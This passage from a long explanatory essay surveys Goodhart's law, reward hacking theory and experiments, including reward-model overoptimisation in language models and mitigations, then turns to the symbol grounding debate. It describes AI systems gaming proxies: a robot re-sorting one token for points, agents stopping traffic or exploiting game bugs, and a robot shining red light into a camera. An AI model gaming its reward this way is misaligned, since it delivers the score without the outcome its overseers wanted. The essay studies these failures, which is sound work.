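where *V* stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the robots average 16 usable tokens and the two variances are equal, a robot with a count of 22 will probably deliver about 19. The buyer is disappointed but has still bought a better robot than average, and under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected result. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this variant seems the easiest to beat, because a buyer who knows the size of the errors can discount high scores in advance. An online reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that it doesn't feel like something the original law was about. That seems fair, since the regularity in this example has not collapsed.

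The link between the score and the goal can break down if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest scores and the goal become negatively correlated. For example, if the camera sometimes glitches and records thousands of tokens, good sorting may partly explain a count slightly above the usual range, but a count of 5,000 is entirely due to the glitch. Among the top scores, the higher ones therefore come from robots whose sorting is closer to average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming that the errors are independent of the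 goal.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for a high score leads outside the range in which the score correlated with the goal. The fast run is an example, because the gripper becomes destructive only above a certain speed. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed to measure.

In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure and breaks its connection with the goal. Suppose robots with new batteries need less charging and sort more tokens, so the robots that rarely visit the charger also sort the most. If a manager rewards robots for skipping the charger, they will make fewer charging trips, but their batteries will be no better, and some will run out of power in the middle of the floor. This can happen even if the manager knows exactly how strong the correlation is.

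Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with aims of their own. If a plant pays inspectors for each misplaced token they find, an inspector can put a few tokens in the wrong bin and then find them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the effects often occur together. The re-sorting loop counts as causal if the robot is just the designer's tool and as adversarial if the robot is an agent with its own goal, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises a related worry that the adversarial category refers to agents while the others have statistical definitions, though its author holds this objection less firmly than the other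 objections. The four categories still give a designer useful questions to ask about a score before anything optimises it.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

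*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Switching from careful to fast sorting has this effect, as the score rises from 16 to 19 while the number of usable tokens falls from 16 to 14.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 point each. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If it instead earns 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no set of rooms earns a higher proxy reward than another set that the owner strictly prefers.

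That holds as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. The robot could clean only the attic, every day, which is worth 1 point under both the proxy and the owner's values. Or it could skip the attic, clean the bedroom nine days in ten and clean the kitchen every day, which is worth 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 to the owner.

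Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose freely among all policies, including those that sometimes act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same total. This is because expected reward adds up in a regular way, so if two reward functions differ at all in how they rank policies, small adjustments to the probabilities of actions will produce a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because small adjustments are still possible among those.

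The proof covers only Markov rewards in environments with a finite number of states and actions, and it requires a continuous range of policies. For any finite list of distinct policies, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward and still cannot be hacked.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A pair of policies counts against a score even if the difference in true reward is tiny or no search would ever find them. For example, a policy that does no dishes but solves climate change would count against a dishwashing score, although no robot is likely to find it. The theorem implies that a designer whose score differs from the goal cannot rule out harm in advance without knowing which policies the robot might find. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, so the theorem doesn't imply that the sorting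 robot will crack tokens.

A factory owner would like to reward the robot only for sorting and leave out everything else the owner cares about. Skalse and colleagues argue that such a narrow reward will always be hackable if one treats it as a proxy for a person's broader values. They recommend using rewards learned from people to train a policy in a safe setting, and testing the policy before anyone relies on it.

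### Leaving things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more specific reason to expect harm. It describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a reward function that includes only some of them. The person always wants more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

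They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content, but the arithmetic works equally well for a sorting line. Suppose that the owner values speed, accuracy, gentle handling and the condition of the robot, and simply adds up the four. The squares of the four amounts cannot total more than 100, so each further unit of speed costs more than the one before. The score counts only speed and accuracy. Start from a gentle, rather slow robot and let it improve its score step by step:

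| Speed and accuracy, each | Handling and condition, each | Score | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. The owner's total also rises at first, because the robot was too slow to begin with, but then falls well below where it started. An owner who stopped checking after the second row would have good reason to trust the score.

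In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with a low enough floor the loss can exceed any limit, whichever attributes the designer leaves out and however the robot searches. Their proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when extra amounts of an attribute become less valuable or harder to produce. The second is that the robot keeps optimising the same incomplete reward indefinitely.

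Neither assumption fits a sorting robot perfectly, because a token can only be destroyed once and somebody eventually switches the robot off. NeurIPS, the conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), gave it a favourable meta-review that included a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. The theorem is less convincing as a forecast of unlimited loss than as an explanation of why an incomplete score tends to help at first and hurt later.

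### Rewarding the means

A reward function can also go wrong by including too much. Designers often add points for useful intermediate steps to speed up learning, as OpenAI's engineers did for Dota. Marklund and colleagues show how this can fail badly in an environment with only three states, which could describe a robot on a sorting line. In the common state, the robot waits for a token. In the next, it holds the token above the right line and loses 1 point for the energy used. In the last, it has delivered the token, which earns *M* points, and then it returns to waiting.

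If *M* = 20 and the robot waits 30 steps for a token on average, a full cycle lasts 32 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 0.59 per step. Suppose the designer then adds a small encouragement, a twentieth of the delivery reward, so that each step spent holding a token above the right line earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Under this proxy, a robot that keeps delivering earns 21 points per cycle, or about 0.66 per step, while one that picks up a token and holds it above the line forever earns 1 point per step. Holding therefore scores higher under the proxy, but under the true reward it earns −1 per step, the lowest rate any policy can get.

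The smallest reward for holding that would stop the deliveries depends on the numbers. The paper's diagram uses *M* = 20 and an average wait of 15 steps, so a cycle lasts 17 steps and earns about 1.24 points per step under the proxy. Stopping the deliveries would take more than 1.25 points for holding, so 1 point is not enough. The danger grows as deliveries become rarer and more valuable.

The formal result concerns a confusion between reward and value. The value of a state is roughly how much better than average things will go from that state onwards, so holding a token above the right line has high value even though it costs energy. Apart from shifting or rescaling the numbers, Marklund and colleagues define a confused proxy as

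proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion. They prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the policy that maximises the proxy is the worst possible one if *M* is large enough and the wait is long enough. They proved this only for the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever two things are true: the most rewarding states are hard to revisit often, and some valuable but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. The blogger's game seems fairly safe in this respect, since new tokens keep arriving.

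The confusion remains when the numbers come from human judgements. In a common method, people compare two short clips of a system's behaviour, and a program works out a reward function from their choices. A judge will prefer the clip in which the robot carries a token towards the right line, because of what is about to happen. If the program treats that choice as a judgement only of what happened within the clip, it will mistake value for reward. Something like this happened in a 2018 study of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to get past a ladder to reach a key, but the trained system climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

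In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives chess as a case where the problem doesn't arise. A player protects the queen only to win, so a designer can reward the result alone, as in Go. Few factory tasks have a goal as clearly defined as winning a chess game.

### Simulations

The theorems show that a proxy can diverge from the goal. Whether it does in practice depends on what a search finds. Researchers have tested this in simulations where they know both the proxy and the true reward.

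Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies across four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained systems on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. They mainly wanted to know whether more capable systems would do more harm, so they varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

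Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly as the networks grew. In the traffic simulation, the real goal was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer slowed down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Tests on the small networks alone would have given little warning of this.

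Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between proxy and true reward in most cases, but systems still exploited some of these correlated proxies.

Part of the result depends on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient without much money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost went up. A wealthy patient, for whom the extra cost matters less, might reasonably call that a success.

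Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. Training often uses a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. To avoid paying for large numbers of human judgements, the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

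It went up and then came down. One of their methods has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The larger *n* is, the further the chosen answers move from what the model would normally write. Calling that distance *d*, they found that the gold score closely followed

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where α and β are numbers that depend on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the one in the previous example). The formula gives a peak at *d* = α/2β and a return to the starting level at twice that distance. They fitted it on values of *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it still held at 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

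Chance error of the regressional kind can't explain the fall, because under that formula the true result keeps rising with the score. The results also partly conflict with those of Pan and colleagues on the effect of size. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more, and that its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A more capable system may be better at finding loopholes, but that evidently depends on the task and on what the researchers measure. Since the gold model was itself a program, the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's, and is only indirect evidence about divergence from what people prefer.

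### When the proxy stays harmless

Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One rewarded the plane in Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. Some of the trained systems, however, found a bug that let the plane sit still at the start of the level. Another of the four proxies gave too little weight to smooth movement in the same game. It did no harm when the researchers varied network size, but in a separate test the true reward eventually fell as training went on.

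The simplest precaution is to stop optimising before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for doing this, and it prevented the drop in every case. However, the rule often stopped optimisation while the true reward could still have risen. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

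Another approach lets the system continue but penalises it for departing from familiar behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary pattern of behaviour in mind, the "base policy". They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. If careful sorting is the base policy, the fast run is reward hacking, because it delivered 14 usable tokens and careful sorting delivered 16. If the fast run had delivered 17, its score of 19 would still have been misleading, but it would not count as hacking under this definition.

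With this definition they can prove that a system will improve the true reward by at least a certain amount if it maximises the proxy minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger. They tested the method on traffic, pandemic response, insulin dosing and a language model, and report that it prevented reward hacking while improving on the base policy.

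What the penalty measures matters. The standard penalty for language models compares the probabilities of individual actions. Gao and colleagues found that this kind of penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the situations the system ends up in. Suppose a robot turns up the speed of its gripper at the start of the shift and otherwise acts normally. Its actions would differ from the careful robot's in only one small way, but its situation would differ for the whole shift, because the careful robot never works with a fast gripper.

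*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and claims to rule out this kind of hacking for reward functions repaired with its procedure. Such guarantees are possible because the standard is lower than the one Skalse and colleagues set. The system only has to do at least as well as a reference policy, so the value of the guarantee depends on how good that policy is.

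Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which an incomplete reward still helps. If the robot can keep everything the reward leaves out unchanged, any increase in the reward is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can update the reward at regular intervals so that it always covers what matters most then. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change things faster than the person can react. On a sorting line, someone might check the bins every hour and add a penalty for cracks when cracked tokens start to appear.

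### When people adopt the score

All these safeguards rely on somebody who still wants usable tokens and will object when the number goes up without them. That person can come to pursue the number instead, through a process the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture". People start with rich, partly unspoken values, enter a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and come to aim for the simple version.

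A shift supervisor might at first use the score as a quick check on the sorting. But the score appears on a screen, managers mention it every morning, and colleagues compare it over lunch. After a year, the supervisor may feel that a shift with 19 points went better than one with 16, and may see a complaint about cracked tokens as a distraction. The robot and the reward function haven't changed, but the supervisor now cares only about the measured reward, as the blogger recommended.

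Value capture is different from gaming a metric. An inspector who plants misplaced tokens knows that doing so does not improve the bins. Manheim and Garrabrant quote the related Campbell's law, that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. With corruption of that kind, somebody still remembers the original goal. Value capture is harder for the person affected to notice, because someone who has adopted the score sees no gap between it and the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) collects real cases of harm from overemphasising metrics and argues that online environments and current business practices make the problem worse.

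Defenders of simple metrics reply, with good reason, that a supervisor's feel for good work is hard to explain to anyone who wasn't there and can hide favouritism or error. A number lets the owner compare two plants, lets a new manager see whether last month's change helped, and gives a worker evidence against a supervisor's unfair complaint. A richer description of good sorting would be more accurate, but two people would apply it differently and neither could easily show that the other was wrong, so some detail has to be left out if people are to compare and check the work at all.

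The reply gives a reason to keep a score and make it public. It gives a weaker reason to adopt the score as an aim, because comparing the plants only requires that both count in the same way. The sorters at both plants can still care about the cracked tokens, and the owner needs them to if anyone is ever going to suggest a better score.

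## The case that a designer's number has no meaning for the machine

The sorters can object to a high score because they know what a cracked token is and what the points were for, but a planner has only the points. The designer reads a reward of −4 as "wrong bin", while the planner adds it to a total and compares that total with others. Harnad's question about symbols applies to the reward as much as to anything else in the program.

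Imagine that somebody moves the planner to a greenhouse, where the rewards come from a thermometer. A small part of the planner's data might look like this:

| The planner's data | In the sorting game | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| State 7, action 0: −4 | Puts a red token on the bottom line | Opens the vent on a cold night |
| State 7, action 1: +1 | Puts a red token on the top line | Keeps the vent shut |

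The planner chooses action 1 in both places. If the two settings match like this throughout, and each action also leads to the same numbered state, the planner will make the same choices in both. Nothing in its data indicates whether it is sorting tokens or keeping tomatoes warm. On this view, the blogger's method makes the task computable, but the task has meaning only for the designer.

A defender of the method could reply that the two machines differ outside the program. One has an arm that moves tokens and the other has a motor that opens a vent, and perhaps the arm makes −4 about tokens. Harnad responded to a version of this reply from supporters of symbolic AI, who had argued that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the program to the world "in the right way". He answered that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of explaining how minds work. He thought that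 people who propose attaching a camera to a program that shuffles symbols underestimate how hard it is to pick out the things those symbols refer to.

### Horses, stripes and tokens

Harnad's proposal builds symbols from the senses. It starts with iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A system can compare two copies and judge how alike they are, but it can't use such copies to decide what counts as a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. For that it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things it might mistake for horses. Harnad thought a system would have to learn most categorical representations, perhaps with a neural network that receives feedback on the names it gives.

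The name attached to such a detector is an elementary symbol, and a system can build further symbols by combining elementary ones. Harnad's example is

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes could use this description to identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad thought meaning required more than a detector with a name attached. A system that only outputs "horse" when shown horses has what he called "an inert taxonomy", and it also needs to combine the names into statements. He also proposed a behavioural test of whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Passing would not guarantee that the symbols meant anything to the system subjectively, but he thought it was as close as anyone could hope to get.

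The referee in the blogger's game has nothing like this, because every colour is already in memory and it never has to recognise red or tell it apart from orange. The step from 64,000 pixels to four numbers looks a little closer to Harnad's proposal, since it discards most of an image and keeps a few features, although the blogger chose those features and the engine already had their values.

A real sorting robot with a camera could come closer. A neural network trained on labelled pictures might learn to ignore scratches and shadows and keep whatever separates red tokens from orange ones. With a second detector for the bottom line, a designer could write

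"misplaced" = "red" & "on the bottom line"

and on Harnad's account the new word would inherit its grounding from the two detectors, provided the system could also use it in statements. The penalty is a different matter. No combination of detectors produces the 4, because the 4 expresses how much somebody minds. So the robot might have a grounded word for the mistake and still have an ungrounded number for how bad it is.

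### No meanings from outside

In their 2005 review, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued that Harnad had assumed some of the meaning he set out to explain. They laid down a requirement called the zero semantic commitment condition. Under this condition, a machine may start with sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, but its builders may not install meanings in any of them, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings later. The machine has to work out its own meanings by interacting with its surroundings and with other machines.

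Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals, and all eight failed. To test Harnad's proposal, they imagined a robot with a camera that is supposed to form the category "quadruped animal". If people train its network on labelled examples, the category comes from those people. If the network groups pictures without labels, somebody still has to build in a bias about which similarities matter and check whether the groups make sense. They judged Kismet, a robotic head at MIT, just as strictly. Its trainer would show it a green object and say "green", then hide the object until Kismet made a similar sound. They considered this little different from uploading a lookup table, because the trainer had supplied the link between the word and the thing.

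One of the eight proposals used a system called CLARION, which learned from rewards by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Taddeo and Floridi objected that "the semantical commitment could not be more explicit," because the programmer had established the tasks and goals, what counted as success and failure, and the rewards and punishments.

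The blogger's −4 breaks the condition in the same way. The designer already knew what a wrong bin was, decided that using it counted as failure, and put that judgement into the machine as a number. Simulated evolution would not help, because a programmer would have to write the fitness formula that decides which robots survive. (Taddeo and Floridi also remarked that the game of Go was too complex for Q-learning. Reinforcement learning has since mastered Go, but their objection never depended on how well such systems perform. They accepted that all eight proposals might work as engineering.)

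Taddeo and Floridi later offered their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), which describes a robot called FOTOC that moves around a laboratory and has a light sensor on each side. It consists of two machines. The first acts, and each kind of action puts it into a particular internal state. The second receives a coarser version of that state, picks an arbitrary symbol, and stores the pair. If the second machine can't distinguish a left turn of 15 degrees from one of 30, both get the same symbol. The symbol's meaning is the internal state that the action produced. Taddeo and Floridi argue that nobody has put any meaning into the robot, because its purpose in turning plays no part in this process.

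FOTOC still has to learn to use its symbols consistently, and the paper brings back something like a reward to explain how. In a simulated population, some places provide more energy to robots that form stable pairs of states and symbols. The paper considers this acceptable because the environment, not a programmer, does the selecting.

For a sorting robot, losing points for a low battery likewise differs from having the battery go flat. The designer wrote the penalty, but a flat battery stops a real robot whatever anyone wrote. That difference seems important, but in a simulation somebody also decides where the energy is and what earns it, so it isn't clear why the objection to CLARION doesn't apply to FOTOC's descendants too.

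### Success for whom?

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) replied that the condition excludes something that meaning requires.

1. If a symbol has a meaning for a system, the system can use it rightly or wrongly.
2. Right and wrong use require a goal. A system without goals isn't trying to do anything, so nothing it does is a success or a failure.
3. A goal has to be built into the system or come from outside.
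4. The condition, as Taddeo and Floridi apply it, forbids both.
5. So no system that satisfies the condition could have symbols that mean anything to it.

Step 4 is the weak point. The condition as worded bans only resources that already have meaning, and Müller accepts that a goal need not already have meaning. He says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no symbols. In practice, though, Taddeo and Floridi rejected systems such as Kismet for having a built-in standard of success, and Müller agrees that this was right under their own rule.

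He then applies the rule to FOTOC. If the robot has goals, it breaks the condition. If it has none, it is like a sunflower turning towards the light, and there is no reason to say its states mean anything. FOTOC's symbols do seem to have this problem. Each one stands for whatever state an action produced, even if the robot performed the action by mistake, so it is hard to see how the robot could use a symbol wrongly.

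Müller also points out that the condition rules out animals. Animals that need food and shelter might, over many generations, come to exchange signals with others of their species about things they care about, but each would be born with needs it didn't work out for itself. If animals are allowed innate needs, we can't conclude that the −4 is meaningless just because a designer supplied it. But Müller considers goals necessary for meaning, not sufficient, so his argument doesn't show that the −4 means anything to the planner.

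The AI researcher Luc Steels thought that engineers had already solved the grounding problem. His 2008 chapter *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, which Müller quotes, relied on robots that have bodies and sensors and act without human intervention once an experiment has started. Taddeo and Floridi describe a guessing game that Steels had earlier helped develop for such robots. Two robots look at the same scene, and each sorts what it sees into categories. One robot names an object, and the other guesses which object the name refers to. Over many rounds they build a shared vocabulary. This goes well beyond the sorting game, because nobody gives the robots a list matching words to objects.

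Müller is unconvinced because the experimenters decided that the robots succeed when they communicate, and chose the settings that made it possible. He asks "'success' to whom?" and compares the experiment to a model of lactation, which doesn't produce milk.

This objection is slightly in tension with his reply to Taddeo and Floridi. If every goal comes from somewhere, the fact that the robots' goal came from the experimenters can't be decisive. A better version of the objection is the view, which Müller attributes to the researcher Ezequiel Di Paolo, that such systems don't have a life, or at least not a precarious one. An animal that misreads a signal may starve, but when the planner loses 4 points, the only effect on it is a change in which action it picks next.

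Müller recommends splitting the question in two and working on the easy problem, which is to explain and reproduce what meaning does for behaviour. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all. He thinks this involves conscious experience and may not be a well-formed question. Someone who builds sorting robots would probably agree with working on the easy problem, although it is harder than writing a reward function because it includes abilities such as recognising a red token in poor light.

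### Can feedback create meaning?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat feedback from people as a way of producing meaning, whereas Taddeo and Floridi treated it as a way of covertly bringing in meaning from outside. The paper is about language models, which calculate with long lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of the symbols that worried Harnad.

They first separate five things that researchers have called grounding. Four of them link words to sensory representations, to other words, to a store of knowledge, or to what the other person in a conversation understands. They argue that none of these four gets a system out of Harnad's circular dictionary, because each links one representation to another. This includes Harnad's own solution, which ties words to sensory patterns without explaining how the patterns come to be about horses. Only the fifth,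 referential grounding, would solve the problem, because it connects a representation to a thing in the world.

Drawing on philosophical theories of mental content, they set two main requirements for a state inside a system to represent something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough, because a representation must be able to be wrong, and smoke can't misrepresent fire. So the state must also have the right history, in which selection or learning gave it the function of carrying that information. For example, some cells in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. When one of these cells fires without an edge present, it misrepresents because it has failed to perform its function.

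Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first requirement indirectly, because they learn from text by people who deal with the world. They compare this to how most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near any, because others have passed the information on. For the second requirement, they point to human feedback. A model trained just to predict the next word has a task that concerns only language. When people rank its answers partly for truthfulness, and training adjusts it to produce answers that rank higher, it also acquires the task of getting facts right, so a false answer is a failure by a standard that concerns the world.

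The same reasoning applies to a sorting robot with a camera and a trained neural network. Suppose a pattern of activity in the network occurs when a red token is in view, and training strengthened it because responding to red tokens avoided the 4-point penalty. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the pattern could represent red tokens, and it would misrepresent an orange one that triggered it in poor light. The reward helped give the pattern its meaning, but the −4 itself still doesn't represent a wrong bin. The blogger's 30-line planner learned nothing from its rewards, so it has no such history.

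If another camera decides when to deduct the 4 points, though, training favoured whatever matched that camera's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The same applies to language models, since raters reward what they believe to be true. As long as the verdicts are right, a pattern that tracks them also tracks the facts. Where the two differ, it is unclear which one training selected the pattern to track.

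Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

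Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. (Luciano Floridi also helped to write the zero semantic commitment condition.) They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person consults reliable texts and interprets them, while a language model produces output that a person then interprets. The model's route is sound for a given question when

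claims drawn from the model's answer ⊆ claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Anything left over is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. People have a further connection to the world, their own experience, which has no counterpart in the model's route.

So they think a language model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. They accept that some of the model's internal states may track features of the world, but say this tracking depends on what people had already grounded. "But inheritance is not possession," they write. The same argument would apply to human feedback, because the raters understand the answers but the model receives only the effect of their rankings.

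The two sides largely agree that text carries information about the world because people put it there. They disagree about whether this borrowed connection counts as grounding. Floridi and colleagues can give a good answer to the uranium example by saying that a person who borrows the word has other concepts that rest on direct experience, which a language model lacks. Their claim that robots also fall short because they process digital representations of sensor data is less convincing. The human eye also turns light into nerve signals, so they need to explain what else robots lack. Their claim about robots is also hard to reconcile with the 2007 paper, which held that a robot with two light sensors could ground its symbols. They acknowledge that philosophers still disagree about whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could do so.

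Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a position between the two. Rhee thinks both sides picture reference too simply, as a hook from a word to a thing. Nobody can inspect the hooks in another person's head, so people judge that someone is talking about Paris because that person can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls the pattern of descriptions, memories, uses and corrections behind an expression its referential profile. People's dealings with the world leave traces of these profiles in language, and training turns the traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. Rhee concludes that the result may be a kind of reference, but one derived from people and unlike theirs.

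By this standard, the −4 has a much weaker claim to meaning than a word in a language model. The planner can only add −4 to a total, while a language model that controlled a sorting robot could explain what a wrong bin is, tell it apart from a damaged token, and accept a correction about which line is for red.

### What the reward refers to

A robot builder may be willing to leave the question of what the machine understands to philosophers, but will still want the reward to be about the right thing. *Environmental goals*, an article on AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with a person who wants an apricot on a plate. The system has only sensor data, such as a camera image, and the person wanted the apricot itself rather than an image of it. A photograph held in front of the lens might produce the same image, and a reward calculated from that image would be just as high.

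Adding a scale under the plate would rule out the photograph, but the reward would then depend on an image and a weight, which something other than an apricot could still produce. People also rely only on their senses, yet a photograph doesn't satisfy a hungry person. They think of the apricot as separate from how it looks, and their goal is the apricot itself. A designer would need the machine's model of the world to contain a similar idea, and to attach the reward to that part of the model.

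The blogger's game avoids this difficulty. The referee calculates the reward from the engine's own record of where each token is, and in the game that record is the token, so a planner can't earn points by fooling a camera. In a real plant, a camera or other sensor has to observe the tokens, and a planner with a good enough model of the plant could discover that shining a red light into the camera takes less effort than sorting.

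A designer who knows that the reward should refer to the tokens themselves must still specify what about them matters. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. He argues that what people want usually depends on things in their own picture of the world that they infer and never observe directly. For example, a supervisor who says "usable token" may be thinking of how the token will behave in a customer's machine next month. A robot's model might predict every camera image and motor current perfectly without containing any single quantity that corresponds to this. Even if it did contain one, the designer would have to find it before they could base the reward on it.

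Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, has proposed a definition of grounding that bears directly on this. A symbol is grounded, on his definition, if it stays reliable evidence of the thing it refers to across many environments. This doesn't require anyone to settle what the symbol means to the machine, so it can be applied to a score. Suppose the designer intends each point for a right placement to stand for one more usable token on the right line. The invented runs of the sorting robot, including the one in which it kept picking up and replacing the same token, then look like this:

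| Run | Points for right placements | Usable tokens | Usable tokens per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Fast | 23 | 14 | 61% |
| Re-sorting one token | 44 | 1 | 2% |

As long as the robot works carefully, a point is perfect evidence of a usable token. In the fast run it is only moderate evidence, and in the re-sorting run it is almost worthless. (These are three ways of behaving in one plant, whereas Armstrong's definition is about environments. But what the robot does is part of the circumstances in which the score has to work.)

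By Armstrong's definition, a score that fails under optimisation was poorly grounded to begin with. This connects Goodhart's law to the grounding problem, since the failure is that a symbol stops being evidence of what it was supposed to refer to. Optimisation is an especially harsh test of grounding because it searches for high scores, and some of the circumstances that produce them may be those in which the score no longer indicates the real goal. Armstrong's requirement resembles the one that Skalse and colleagues set for an unhackable proxy, but it is looser, because a score can be well grounded across the conditions a plant is likely to meet and still fail under some policy that no search would find.

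Whether the score is well grounded depends on what it is supposed to refer to. If a point means only "the robot put a token on the line for its colour", it is perfectly reliable in all three runs, including the absurd one, where the robot did this 44 times. The score is badly grounded only as a sign of usable tokens, which is what the designer intended it to be. Applying Armstrong's definition therefore requires somebody to say what the score is for, and Wentworth's problem is that people find this hard to say in terms a machine can use.

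### Three things called grounding

The blogger, Armstrong and Harnad use "grounding" for three different things, each of which can occur without the others. For the blogger, it is turning a task into a problem that a computer can work on. For Armstrong, it is a reliable link between a symbol and something in the world. For Harnad, it is meaning for the machine itself.

The mercury in a thermometer reliably tracks the temperature, but it means nothing to the thermometer and doesn't give a computer a problem to solve. A factory owner who asks for the tokens to be "sorted sensibly" knows what the words mean but hasn't yet given a computer a problem to solve either. A program can also maximise a well-defined number that tracks nothing anyone cares about.

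The sorting game clearly achieves the blogger's kind of grounding. It doesn't achieve Harnad's, because the referee has no detectors of the sort he proposed and the −4 marks success only for the designer. Even the more generous account of Coelho Mollo and Millière requires a history of selection or learning, and the 30-line planner has never learned anything.

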